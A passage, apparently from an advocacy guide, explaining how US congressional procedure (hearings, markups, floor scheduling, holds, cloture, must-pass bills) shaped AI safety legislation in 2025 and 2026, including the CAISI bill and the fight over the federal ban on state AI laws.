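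State legislatures are generally more open than Congress. In many of them, anyone can sign up to testify, though they may get only two minutes. In California, committee staff publish an analysis of each bill that lists its supporters and opponents.

### Whether testimony changes anything

There is a huge amount of data on hearings but little good evidence about their effects. In *How Are Politicians Informed?* (2023), Pamela Ban, Ju Yeon Park and Hye Young You assembled records of 74,082 congressional hearings and 755,540 witnesses from 1960 to 2018. They found that some kinds of witness provide much more analysis than others, and that partisan considerations affect whom committees invite. A balanced panel is therefore a choice the committee makes. The study explains how information reaches Congress but not what members do with it.

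For *Interest Organizations, Information, and Policy Innovation in the U.S. Congress* (2007), Paul Burstein and Elizabeth Hirsh took a random sample of policy proposals, classified what witnesses told committees about each, and checked whether Congress enacted it. Proposals were more likely to be enacted when witnesses gave evidence that the policy would work. That is encouraging for technical experts, but the sample was small and the testimony wasn't randomly assigned, so the evidence may not have caused the enactments.

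The effect of a hearing is hard to measure because chairs tend to hold hearings on bills they already plan to advance. Suppose a committee receives 100 bills and the chair has already decided to advance ten of them. She holds hearings on nine of those ten, and on nine of the other ninety to please colleagues. Half of the bills with hearings then advance, compared with one of the 82 without. Hearings appear to multiply a bill's chances about fortyfold, even though in this example they have no effect. The effect of what witnesses say is hard to measure for a similar reason, since a chair who favors a bill can invite witnesses who will say it works.

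Advocates can best use testimony to give facts and wording to members who are still working out the details. It is much less likely to win over a hostile chair.

### Staff negotiations and the substitute

Before a markup, committee staff from both parties go through the bill with the sponsor's office, the affected agency and the outside groups they trust or fear. They usually put what they agree on into a substitute amendment, which replaces the introduced text and becomes the version that members amend. The chair often offers the substitute. Brian Babin, the Texas Republican who chairs the House Science Committee, offered one for a bill on earthquake research, according to the committee.

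Anyone who wants to change the substitute at markup must persuade a majority of the committee. If it includes a safety group's clause on internal testing, a company that dislikes the clause needs the votes to strike it, and if it omits the clause, the safety group needs the votes to add it. House committees normally announce a markup three days ahead and publish the text at least 24 hours ahead, so a group that first sees the substitute when it is published may have only a day to read it, draft a correction and find a member to offer it.

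Richard Hall found a similar pattern in *Participation in Congress* (1996), which used committee records and staff interviews to study three House committees. On most bills, a few members did most of the work, much of it before the formal meeting, and the rest of the committee mostly went along.

A committee may have no bill to mark up if negotiators can't agree on one. In late September, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that it was unclear whether Senate negotiators could introduce a bill before the election.

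### The House Science markup of June 25, 2026

Babin's committee approved all ten AI bills it took up in one morning, eight of them unanimously. The most important for AI safety was H.R. 9363, which the committee approved 29 to 0. The bill would write CAISI into law, making it harder for a future Commerce Secretary to close the center. Obernolte, Babin and Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, introduced it together, according to *Ranking Member Lofgren's Opening Statement at Full Committee Markup* (Lofgren, 2026).

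Apart from the substitutes, the House Science Committee lists 20 amendments to the ten bills. Eleven passed by voice vote, two failed, and members withdrew the other seven. Democrats, then in the minority, wrote nine of the eleven that passed, so an outsider with a modest technical improvement could have done well with a minority sponsor. Three such amendments went into the CAISI bill, including one from George Whitesides, a California Democrat, that has the center evaluate trends in AI systems doing AI research on their own.

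H.R. 9363 authorizes $20 million a year for CAISI for fiscal years 2027 through 2032, while Congress had provided up to $10 million for 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). An authorization only permits spending, and the appropriations committees decide each year how much CAISI gets. Obernolte called his own bill's figure "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million. He then withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know the right amount and that it would be clearer when the bill was ready for the floor. He also withdrew an amendment to lift a cap on how many technical experts the center could hire.

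In *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*, Babin said he fully supported higher funding and thought the figure should perhaps exceed what the amendments proposed, but he wanted to authorize CAISI "in a manner that does not undermine future progress on the bill." The committee approved $20 million even though both the sponsor and the chairman wanted more. Babin didn't say what would undermine the bill's progress. He probably expected a larger sum to reduce support for the bill among Republican leaders or members who dislike new spending, none of whom had to be at the markup.

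Obernolte gained several things by offering his amendment and then withdrawing it. His $100 million figure is now in the public record under a Republican's name, and Babin committed to working with the sponsors on the number. Because the committee never voted the increase down, nobody can claim later that it rejected more funding. A losing vote would also have forced some members to oppose an increase they might support in a few months.

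Those gains can be lost quickly, because a chairman's commitment is not enforceable and this one depends on the bill reaching the floor while Babin is still in charge. If Congress doesn't finish the bill by January 3, it expires, and a Democrat takes over the committee. Zoe Lofgren of California, its senior Democrat, withdrew a funding amendment of her own that morning, so she would already be familiar with the subject. A group that wants the $100 million should send both parties' staff a budget showing how CAISI would spend it.

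Luz Rivas, another California Democrat, had prepared an amendment to a bill on measuring data centers' energy and water use. It would have let NIST study the effects on nearby communities, but according to Roll Call, she didn't offer it. "The majority threatened to pull the bill if I even offered this amendment," she told the committee, adding that she didn't know whether the decision came from Babin or his staff. Babin replied that he encouraged debate, but that members should never assume the committee would consider an amendment just because someone offered it.

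The threat worked because the bill's sponsor was a fellow Democrat, Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia. If Rivas had insisted on her amendment, her party would have lost a bill it wanted and she still wouldn't have gotten the amendment. The committee approved the bill 34 to 1.

The official records barely show any of this. The committee majority's list omits the Rivas amendment. House Science Committee Democrats' *Full Committee Markup of Ten AI Bills* lists it as "withdrawn" but lists other abandoned amendments as "offered and withdrawn," which fits her account. Someone who read only the majority's page would see a bill with two uncontroversial changes and almost no opposition.

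Bargaining happens before the markup mainly because the chair can pull a bill. Members also dislike surprises in public, especially on technical subjects, and tend to vote against wording their staff haven't read. An amendment's sponsor therefore normally knows before the markup begins whether it will pass. Outsiders should find out too, by asking the chair's staff at least a week ahead what they would accept.

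After the vote, committee staff write a report explaining the bill, and the Congressional Budget Office estimates its cost. The report isn't law, but agencies and some judges consult it. If a bill requires tests for "loss of control," a sentence in the report can clarify that the phrase doesn't cover a chatbot that ignores a word limit. Members don't vote on the report line by line, so adding that sentence is much easier than amending the bill.

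### Whether AI should have its own committee

After the September warnings, several Senate Democrats concluded that the existing committees were too slow or too scattered to handle AI. Keith (2026) reports in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* that Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico called for a bipartisan select committee, arguing that Congress needed a dedicated institution to keep up with the technology. A chamber creates a select committee for a particular purpose, often temporarily. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked for the committee to have leaders from both parties, subpoena power and a duty to recommend legislation, according to his office's *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*.

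The idea then became part of a leadership contest. On November 12, Chris Van Hollen of Maryland announced that he would challenge Chuck Schumer for majority leader. A week later, John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to both men asking for a "day-one plan" on AI (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). He suggested creating a select committee to complement the existing ones and considering a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. Five months earlier, the Whitesides amendment had called only for a study of the subject by CAISI.

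Van Hollen responded by proposing to create a bipartisan joint committee, strengthen oversight by existing committees and revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which once advised Congress on technical questions. Schumer's spokesperson said Schumer had been working for months with incoming committee chairs on an agenda that could "hit the ground running" in January. Both positions appear in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader* (Giella, 2026).

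The main argument for a new committee is Van Hollen's observation that AI touches every standing committee in the Senate. A comprehensive bill might cover export controls, liability, cybersecurity and workers, and no existing chair has authority over all of them. A dedicated committee could hire specialists and keep working on AI after news coverage fades. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues for a joint committee on the ground that automated AI research is dangerous and leaves little time to act.

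The standing committees can argue, with good reason, that a new committee might add a veto point without removing any. Most temporary select committees can't report bills, and as a rule neither can Congress's existing joint committees, so their proposals still go to the standing committee chairs. A new committee would also need members, staff and office space before it could start work, while the Commerce Committee already has a CAISI bill that it approved once before. A leader under pressure to schedule a vote could also say that the new committee was still studying the issue.

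The House's select committee on competition with China shows that an advisory committee can nonetheless produce a law quickly. On March 5, 2024, its chairman and senior Democrat introduced the bill to force the sale of TikTok. The select committee couldn't report the bill, so it went to Energy and Commerce, which approved it 50 to 0 two days later, and the House passed it the following week. The select committee supplied a bipartisan text and a lot of attention, but the bill moved that fast only because Energy and Commerce, which could have blocked it, was willing to approve it.

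Luján and Hickenlooper both sit on the Commerce Committee and sponsored the CAISI bill that stalled in 2024. The bill had already cleared committee but never got a final vote, a problem that a select committee would not have solved. One of the best arguments for bypassing the standing committees also weakens in January, when Democrats take every Senate chair and Cruz can no longer decide what Commerce considers.

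If the Senate creates a new body, the resolution that sets it up will determine whether it can report legislation. A select committee with that authority could send bills to the full Senate, as the Intelligence Committee does, but the chairs of standing committees would lose jurisdiction and might well resist. Opponents can filibuster such a resolution, so Democrats could need the same four Republicans they need for an AI bill. A joint committee would also require the House to agree.

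Advocates should also care whether a committee's meetings are public. In 2023 Schumer ran much of the Senate's AI work through private forums, which led to a list of priorities the next year. Hickok and Rotenberg, who objected to the off-the-record meetings at the time, call them a consequential mistake in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (2026). Private meetings can make senators more candid, but they also keep outsiders from hearing and correcting mistaken claims.

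House Democrats have involved their standing committees more closely. Their leader, Hakeem Jeffries, set up a party commission on AI in December 2025 with Lieu as one of three co-chairs. The senior Democrats on Science and on Energy and Commerce joined as ex officio co-chairs, according to *Leader Jeffries Announces New House Democratic Commission* (2025), from Rep. Zoe Lofgren's office. Lieu promised Jeffries a framework by the end of 2026, and has since become chair of the House Democratic caucus. The people most likely to control the relevant committees will therefore have helped shape the plan before it reaches them. The idea of a select committee has also had Republican support in the House. Obernolte told Axios' *What we're hearing* (2025) in February 2025 that he was pushing for one.

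The Senate question was still open at the end of November. On November 23, Giella reported that 16 Democratic senators supported Schumer, six supported Van Hollen, three opposed Schumer without backing anyone else, and 31 had taken no clear position.

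## Getting a floor vote in the House and Senate

Committee approval only makes a bill eligible for a floor vote. The bill goes onto a calendar, a list of measures that the full chamber may take up but doesn't have to. The Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved the CHATBOT Act, a bill from Ted Cruz and the Hawaii Democrat Brian Schatz that would let parents oversee their children's use of AI chatbots. In a press release, *Cruz, Schatz's CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor*, the committee announced that the bill would "now advance to the full Senate for consideration." The Senate would still consider it only if the majority leader found time for it or all 100 senators agreed to pass it without debate.

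Leaders may leave a popular bill waiting because the vote might split their party or annoy the president, or because they want to save the bill for a larger package. Often they wait simply because nobody is pressing them, so a bill that 400 members mildly like can easily lose floor time to one that 20 members insist on.

These are the main routes to a final vote:

| Route | Votes needed | Who must be persuaded | What text can still change |
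|---|---|---|---|
| House: suspension of the rules | Two thirds of those voting | The majority leader, and enough of both parties | Negotiators can rewrite the bill beforehand, but nobody can amend it on the floor |
| House: special rule | A majority for the rule, then a majority for the bill | The Speaker and the Rules Committee | Whatever the rule allows |
| House: discharge petition | 218 signatures, then a majority | Some members of the majority party, against their leaders' wishes | Usually little, unless the petitioners' own rule allows amendments |
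| Senate: unanimous consent | None, if nobody objects | Every senator | Anything, if every senator accepts it |
| Senate: cloture | 60 to end debate, then a majority | The majority leader and 60 senators | Amendments on almost any subject before cloture, only closely related ones after it |

### How the House decides what to vote on

In September 2026, some House Democrats asked Speaker Johnson to delay the recess until the House had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). Johnson controlled the schedule, and the House recessed early, as McDaniel (2026) reported in *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI*.

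The House passes most of its bills under suspension of the rules, which limits debate to 40 minutes. The majority leader draws up the list of these bills, and committee chairs ask him for places on it. The list for November 30 had twelve measures, according to Newsroom America's *House Returns Monday to Vote on Whistleblower, Transplant and Boxing Bills* (2026). Five were marked "as amended," meaning that members would vote on a revised text and couldn't amend it further.

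An advocate who wants different wording therefore has to get it into that text before the vote. For example, Obernolte's $100 million a year for CAISI could go into a suspension version of H.R. 9363 if Babin, Majority Leader Scalise and the Democrats agreed. But House Republicans' internal guidelines have long discouraged using suspension for bills that create programs or raise authorized spending. Leaders can waive the guidelines, though a bigger sum would give them a reason not to schedule the bill.

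A bill that can't get two thirds of the vote normally needs a special rule, a resolution from the Rules Committee that sets the terms of debate. The majority party holds nine of the committee's thirteen seats, and the Speaker effectively chooses who fills those nine. Members submit amendments in advance, and the committee decides which ones the House may vote on. It can allow all of them (now very rare), some or none. It can also write a change to the bill into the rule, so that the House adopts the change when it adopts the rule, without a separate vote.

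One rule can cover several unrelated bills. A rule planned for December 1 covered bills on insider trading, real estate agents and franchises, according to Newsroom America's *House Returns Tuesday to Take Up Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026). The House has to adopt the rule before it can take up the bills, which gives a small group in the majority party some leverage. In 2023 and 2024, Republican dissidents defeated several of their own leaders' rules.

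A discharge petition lets House members bypass the Speaker. If 218 of them sign, they can take a bill from a committee that has held it for 30 legislative days (days on which the House meets), or bring up a special rule they wrote themselves. They must then wait seven more legislative days before calling for the vote. The signatures are public, so a member of the majority party who signs is openly defying the leadership. *The Discharge Rule in the House* (2003), by Richard Beth of the Congressional Research Service, counts 563 petitions from 1931 through 2002. Only 47 got enough signatures, and two of the measures became law.

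Those figures miss the cases in which a petition makes leaders give in. In 2025, House members used a discharge petition to force a vote on the Epstein files. Only four Republicans signed, along with 214 Democrats. Once the petition had 218 signatures, Johnson brought the bill up himself under suspension of the rules, and it passed 427 to 1. About 200 Republicans who hadn't signed the petition voted for the bill when they could no longer avoid a vote.

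An AI safety bill could benefit in the same way if a few members of the majority were willing to go first. Opponents of state AI laws could use the procedure too. From January, House Republicans would need at least 42 Democratic signatures to force a vote on overriding those laws.

### The bills that cleared committee in the summer of 2026

Eleven AI bills had cleared House committees by September 17, but none had reached the floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The eleven presumably include the ten that the House Science Committee approved on June 25. Those ten still appear to be waiting for a floor vote, since none was on the House floor lists for November 30, December 1 or December 2. The December 2 list had four bills, according to Newsroom America's *House Floor Today* (2026).

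A shortage of floor time is a poor explanation, because debating all ten bills for 40 minutes each would take less than seven hours. The House scheduled ten bills from the Natural Resources Committee for a single day in November, according to Newsroom America's *House to Vote on Public Lands Bills, Franchise and Scam Syndicate Measures* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *Text of Bills for the Week of Dec. 7, 2026* (2026) lists ten measures about post offices.

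Leaders did not avoid AI entirely. In the week of Saxena's count, the House passed a bill on how data centers affect energy costs. But in *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs*, St. George (2026) expected no vote on AI regulation soon.

None of the ten drew more than one opposing vote in committee, so lack of support isn't the explanation either. It seems more likely that Republican leaders saw little to gain from AI votes while Trump was calling the danger a hoax, or that they wanted to save the bills for a larger package. Scalise's preference for AI bills from Energy and Commerce probably also hurt the bills' chances.

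Something similar happened in 2024. That September, the House Science Committee approved nine AI bills by voice vote, but DLA Piper (2024) warned that they might fail for lack of time rather than because of controversy. The Computing Research Association's *House Science Committee Passes Nine Bills* (2024) described the CREATE AI Act as the most likely to become law. That bill would have given researchers access to computing power and data, and the Senate Commerce Committee had already approved a version. Axios (2024) described it as "ready for floor action in both chambers," but it expired.

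Four of the nine titles were among the ten bills of June 2026: the CREATE AI Act, the NSF AI Education Act, the LIFT AI Act and the Workforce for AI Trust Act. The House Science Committee's list of votes shows only one vote against the four combined. Lack of time was a fair explanation in 2024, when the committee acted less than four months before the Congress ended, but it explains less in 2026, when the House had more than six months left.

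The ten bills could still pass the House before January 3, since leaders can add a suspension bill at short notice. Rep. Lofgren's office said in the summer that she hoped they would. But the Senate would then have to pass them too, in the days remaining.

### How the Senate decides what to vote on

The Senate's presiding officer calls on the majority leader before any other senator, so the leader gets the first chance to propose what to take up. That proposal, called a motion to proceed, is normally open to debate, and opponents can filibuster it before the Senate reaches the bill.

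If the leader asks for cloture on the motion to proceed on a Monday, senators vote on Wednesday. If 60 agree, opponents can still use up to 30 more hours. The Senate then takes up the bill on Thursday evening, and the leader has to ask for cloture again, this time on the bill itself. The final vote might come the following Tuesday, more than a week after the first request, even though the bill has 60 supporters. Passing ten such bills one at a time would take months, so a leader with a few weeks left before an election won't do this for many bills.

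Even a bill sponsored by the Senate majority leader can need votes from the other party. In July 2024 the Commerce Committee approved the AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act, led by John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat (Axios, 2024). Thune became majority leader the following January. In September 2026 he was working on a successor with Klobuchar and Cruz. According to sources in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026), it was the only AI safety bill with a chance before 2027. Thune told Roll Call that he would see whether it "gets any traction." He controlled the schedule, but with 53 Republicans he needed at least seven Democrats to reach 60 votes.

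The Senate passes most of its uncontroversial bills by unanimous consent. The leaders' staff ask every office whether anyone objects, and if nobody does, the bill can pass in under a minute on a nearly empty floor. A senator places a hold by telling her party leader that she would object. The majority leader can still go through cloture, but for a minor bill a hold is effectively a veto. Senators are supposed to disclose many of their holds after two days of session, but they can easily avoid this.

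A senator may place a hold for reasons unrelated to the bill. She might block a CAISI bill, for example, because she wants the Commerce Department to answer a letter about fisheries. Advocates should therefore find out who placed the hold and what that senator wants before they rewrite anything. If she objects to the text, the sponsor can negotiate a substitute with her, and the full Senate can adopt it when it passes the bill.

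Senators can propose amendments to a bill that goes through cloture, and before cloture the amendments usually don't have to concern the bill's subject. But the majority leader can block other senators' amendments by filling all the available places with his own. Senators then negotiate a short list of amendments that will get votes. A safety group with a good amendment needs a senator who will hold up agreement on the list until it includes that amendment.

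### Cruz's objection to the AI Safety Board

On September 29, 2026, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate for unanimous consent to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which would create an AI Safety Board. Schatz and Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, joined him in seeking passage. Cruz objected, which ended the attempt. Two days later, Warner said he would keep pushing the bill (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

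Warner had already proposed such a board in July, in a broader bill, the Secure A.I. Development Act. The bill would put an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board in NIST and make developers register their frontier models. Developers would also have to give the National Security Agency a model's weights at least 21 days before release, or pay at least $100,000 for every day the model stayed available. PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* lists these terms. Incident reporting would be voluntary, according to Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026).

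A senator doesn't have to give a reason for objecting, but Cruz had several. He was negotiating the rival bill with Thune and Klobuchar, and two weeks earlier he had said that his committee was "working hard" on a possible AI markup. If the Senate had passed Warner's bill, Democrats would have had less reason to compromise on the rival bill. Cruz also wanted less regulation than Warner did. In 2025 he had led the Senate push to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws (Mintz 2025). He still worked with Schatz, a Democrat, on chatbots and children, so the disagreement was about frontier AI rather than about working with Democrats.

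Warner almost certainly didn't expect to succeed. Any of 53 Republicans could stop him, and the House had already left, so the bill couldn't have become law before the election. But the attempt took only a few minutes of floor time, and it put a named Republican on record against an AI safety bill on the day that AI executives signed a voluntary accord at the White House. It also helped Warner, who had made AI a defining issue of his reelection campaign. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, count his bill as one of two AI safety bills that Republican senators blocked from fast passage that month.

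An objection can also start a negotiation. In June 2024 Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, blocked the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue. Schumer complained on the floor that "only one member" had blocked it, according to Axios (2024). The Senate passed the bill by unanimous consent the following month. The House didn't act, so the Senate had to pass it again in January 2026. The bill still wasn't law in August 2026, when Steptoe's tracker listed only one enacted AI law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act on intimate images.

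Lummis needed to be satisfied with one fairly narrow bill, but Cruz had a competing bill, so a few changes of wording probably wouldn't have won him over. A public failure can also make a bill look hopeless. When another technology bill failed the same way in 2024, Axios' *Tech policy bills to watch* (2024) cited the failure as a sign that the issue was stalled until after the election. A sponsor should probably try this only if she wants the publicity or knows what the objector would accept.

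### Whether the hurdles do any good

The best argument for these hurdles is that they protect people who would otherwise lose. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were planning to override state AI laws, and Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, opposed doing so if the federal standard was too weak. Republicans held 53 seats, so without the filibuster her party's objections would have mattered much less. Safety advocates who resent the 60-vote threshold at other times may well have been glad of it then.

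Defenders also argue that laws with support from both parties last longer, and there is some evidence for this. *After Enactment* (2010), by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell, followed federal domestic programs created since 1971 and found that a program was more likely to be ended when Congress's partisan makeup had moved away from that of the Congress that created it. A program that both parties wanted should therefore be safer, although the study doesn't show that a 60-vote rule produces such programs. Durability also has a drawback in AI policy, because if Congress needs 60 senators to correct a computing threshold that has become useless, the threshold may stay in the law for years.

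The argument that delay allows deliberation is weaker. Delay does give people time to find mistakes, and several of the AI bills have some worth fixing. But a filibuster now usually means that the Senate doesn't debate the bill at all, and the House Science bills have gone five months without being scheduled, with nobody deliberating about them.

Those bills are also the best evidence for the complaint that the process favors inaction, because the hurdles stop bills that few people object to as well as ones that divide the parties. Protecting a minority is a good reason to delay a bill that the minority opposes, but it doesn't justify delaying the CREATE AI Act, which the same committee approved without opposition in two successive Congresses.

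Still, the filibuster gets too much of the blame. In *The Limits of Party* (2020), James Curry and Frances Lee examined majority parties' priorities over several decades and found that when one party controlled Congress and the presidency, disagreement among its own members sank more of its plans than the filibuster did. September 2026 fits that pattern fairly well. Johnson didn't want an AI safety vote, the House has no filibuster, and Republican senators told Roll Call that their weekly policy lunch had barely touched on AI regulation. Abolishing the 60-vote rule that month would not have produced an AI safety law, and might have made it easier to pass a law overriding state AI laws.

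In January the filibuster will matter more, because Democratic leaders will be able to bring up an AI safety bill whenever they like and Senate Republicans will still have the votes to block it.

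## Attaching AI provisions to must-pass bills

A sponsor who can't get floor time for an AI bill can try to add its text to a bill that leaders will schedule anyway. The usual choice is the annual defense bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, which Congress has passed every year since 1961. The leaders of the House Science Committee introduced the National AI Initiative Act in March 2020. It never passed either chamber on its own, but it became law on January 1, 2021, as part of the defense bill. It created a White House office to coordinate AI research and required NIST to write a framework for managing AI risks. Trump had vetoed the defense bill for other reasons and Congress overrode him, so the AI provisions became law without needing their own two-thirds majority in each chamber.

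The TikTok bill also had to be attached to a larger bill to pass. It moved quickly through the House but stalled in the Senate until House leaders added a revised version to a foreign aid package in April 2024. The revision gave TikTok's owner about nine months to sell instead of six, which satisfied Cantwell, then chair of the Senate Commerce Committee. The package became law within days.

Combining several measures into one bill saves leaders floor time and spares members a separate vote on each part. A senator can support the defense bill and tell critics of its AI section that she was voting for a military pay raise.

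Some "must-pass" bills are more urgent than others. If Congress fails to pass spending bills, agencies close. The defense bill mostly sets policy and authorizes spending that other bills provide, so little happens if it is late. Since the 1977 fiscal year, Congress has finished it an average of 45 days after the fiscal year began, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). Negotiators can therefore hold the bill for weeks over a provision they dislike.

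### Four ways in

A provision is safest in the text the committee starts from, because opponents then need the votes to remove it. In 2026 the leaders of the House Armed Services Committee published most of their starting text on May 26, nine days before the full committee met to amend it. Their Senate counterparts did nearly all of this work in closed session. Outsiders who want a provision in the starting text have to reach committee staff by early spring, before any text is public.

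The House drafts also contained text for the committee's report, such as instructions for the Pentagon to brief Congress on a subject. These instructions aren't law, but the Pentagon usually follows them because the same committee writes next year's bill. An advocate who can't get a testing requirement into the bill might get a request for a briefing on AI testing into the report.

The next opportunity is a floor amendment. The House Rules Committee allowed 320 floor amendments to the 2026 bill, and leaders often group the uncontroversial ones so the House can pass each group with one vote. In the Senate, the two senators managing the bill collect amendments that nobody opposes into a managers' package, which the Senate adopts all at once. One objection, especially from the chair whose committee would normally handle the subject, is usually enough to keep an amendment out of the package.

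Finally, leaders can add or remove almost anything while they negotiate the final text. For the defense bill, the main negotiators are the chairs and senior minority members of the two Armed Services committees. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce sent its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) to those four people in October. An AI provision outside military policy also needs the consent of the committees responsible for it, and often of party leaders.

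Spending bills can also carry AI provisions, but narrower ones. They can fund CAISI or bar an agency from spending money to enforce a particular rule. House rules discourage using them to change permanent law, and a spending restriction normally expires at the end of the fiscal year.

### Conference and informal talks

In a formal conference, each chamber appoints negotiators to settle the differences between the two chambers' bills. If the House bill gives CAISI $20 million and the Senate bill gives it $100 million, the negotiators can choose either figure or one in between. If neither bill mentions state AI laws, they aren't supposed to add a ban on those laws, although each chamber can waive that restriction. A majority of each chamber's negotiators must sign the final agreement.

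In recent years leaders have mostly skipped the formal conference for the defense bill. The four committee leaders and their staffs negotiate a new bill in private and put its text into whatever measure is convenient. In 2025 they used S. 1071, which began as a proposal to remove one man's remains from a national cemetery in Texas. LegisLetter's *S. 1071* shows that it became law on December 18 and created, among much else, a National Security and Defense Artificial Intelligence Institute. Because conference rules don't apply to informal talks, negotiators can add new provisions at the last moment.

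A provision in both chambers' bills usually survives because the negotiators have little to argue about. If only one chamber's bill includes it, the other chamber's negotiators can refuse it, and its supporters have to give something up to keep it. In October 2025 the Senate passed its defense bill 77 to 20, ExecutiveGov reported. That version included the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer advanced AI chips to American customers before selling them to China. The House version didn't. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lobbied against the measure with White House backing, and negotiators dropped it, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

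Even a provision that both chambers support can be left out of the final bill. In 2026, Republicans in both chambers voted to rename the Defense Department the Department of War, a priority for Trump, but both final texts released in December omit the change (Cole 2026, *Competing defense bills emerge*).

### The 2025 ban on state AI laws

Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee published their part of that year's budget bill on May 11, 2025. It gave the Commerce Department $500 million to modernize its computer systems with AI. It also barred states, with some exceptions, from enforcing their laws on AI models, AI systems and automated decisions for ten years.

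The committee approved the text three days later, and on May 22 the House passed the whole bill, 215 to 214. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, voted for it, but said in June that she hadn't known about the ban and would have voted no if she had. Her no vote would have defeated the bill, although Republican leaders would presumably have removed the ban or found another vote.

Republicans put the ban in this bill because they were using reconciliation, which limits Senate debate to 20 hours and so prevents a filibuster. But reconciliation bills are subject to the Byrd rule, which lets any senator object to a provision that doesn't change federal spending or revenue, or whose effect on the budget is "merely incidental" to some other purpose. If the presiding officer agrees, the provision comes out unless 60 senators vote to keep it. Staff from both parties argue these questions to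 the parliamentarian before the bill reaches the floor, so that sponsors can still rewrite a provision.

A plain ban on state laws has almost no effect on the federal budget, so Cruz, whose committee handled this part of the Senate bill, made it a condition for receiving federal money. His version added $500 million to a $42.45 billion broadband grant program, and a state that wanted the new money would have to stop enforcing its AI laws. The parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, accepted this approach. Democrats objected that the wording also put states' existing grants at risk, and she asked Cruz to make clear that the condition applied only to the $500 million.

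That request weakened the ban considerably, because states could at least try to keep their AI laws by turning down the new money. If the 50 states and six other recipients had split $500 million evenly, each would have received about $9 million, and California was unlikely to give up its AI laws for that. But Cantwell warned that the revised wording could also put the older grants at risk, so a cautious state might have stopped enforcing its laws anyway.

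Opposition grew while Cruz was rewriting the provision. Forty attorneys general from both parties had written to Congress against the House version in May. On June 27, seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked Senate leaders to remove the provision. Child-safety groups, including Common Sense Media, also campaigned against it. The governors probably mattered most at that point, because Senate Democrats already opposed the ban and only Republicans were left to persuade.

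One of those Republicans was Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state had passed a law in 2024 protecting musicians from AI imitations of their voices. On June 29 she and Cruz announced a compromise that cut the ban to five years and exempted several kinds of state law, including those on child safety and on the use of a person's name, likeness or voice. But a law qualified for the exemption only if it did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Opponents pointed out that a company could use that phrase to challenge the laws the compromise was meant to exempt, since almost any child-safety rule burdens a chatbot company somewhat.

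Blackburn withdrew her support the next day, saying the language was unacceptable to the people who most needed protection. She then joined Cantwell's amendment to remove the ban, along with Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, and Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat.

Before the final vote on a reconciliation bill, senators can demand votes on one amendment after another, in what is called a vote-a-rama. This let Cantwell get a vote that Thune could not easily have blocked. At about four in the morning on July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it, and Cruz voted to remove his own provision.

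### What 99 to 1 measured

The amendment to remove the ban needed 51 votes if everyone voted. All 47 Democrats supported it, so four Republicans were enough. Blackburn and Collins were sponsors, and Hawley had attacked the ban for weeks. Once it was clear that a fourth Republican would join them, the others had nothing to gain by voting to keep a ban that was going to fail and that their governors and many parents' groups opposed. The vote therefore can't show that almost no senator wanted to override state AI laws, though advocates often cite it as proof.

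Fifty-two Republicans voted to remove the ban. The number who would have done so if their own vote had decided the matter could be anywhere from four to 52, though Cruz clearly would not have. Blackburn said that Congress should not block state laws until it had passed federal protections to replace them, so she objected to this particular ban but not to overriding state law in general.

Tillis had announced two days earlier that he wouldn't run again. Mitch McConnell was also retiring but voted with the majority, so Tillis's vote is only weak evidence that other Republicans were worried about voters.

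The House vote in May isn't a better measure of opinion, because it also covered taxes, Medicaid and hundreds of other things. Neither chamber held a recorded vote on the ban by itself while its fate was still in doubt. The best evidence of opinion comes from before the Senate roll call, when Cruz halved the length of the ban and added exemptions but still couldn't keep Blackburn's support. So the ban was probably short of a majority by the end, though perhaps by only a few votes.

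The 99 to 1 vote shows that by that morning, nearly all senators thought it was politically safer to be on record against the ban than for it. The vote gave opponents a useful number to cite, but it didn't commit any senator to voting the same way on a different text.

### The second attempt, in the defense bill

Less than five months later, Republican leaders tried again. In mid-November 2025, Scalise said they were considering the annual defense bill as a vehicle for overriding state AI laws. Trump then urged Congress to set a single federal standard, in either the defense bill or a separate one.

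Both chambers had already passed their defense bills, and neither version overrode state AI laws. In a formal conference, the negotiators would have needed a waiver to add a provision that did. In informal talks, they could add one by agreeing among themselves, but the final bill would still need Democratic votes in the Senate, where defense bills can be filibustered.

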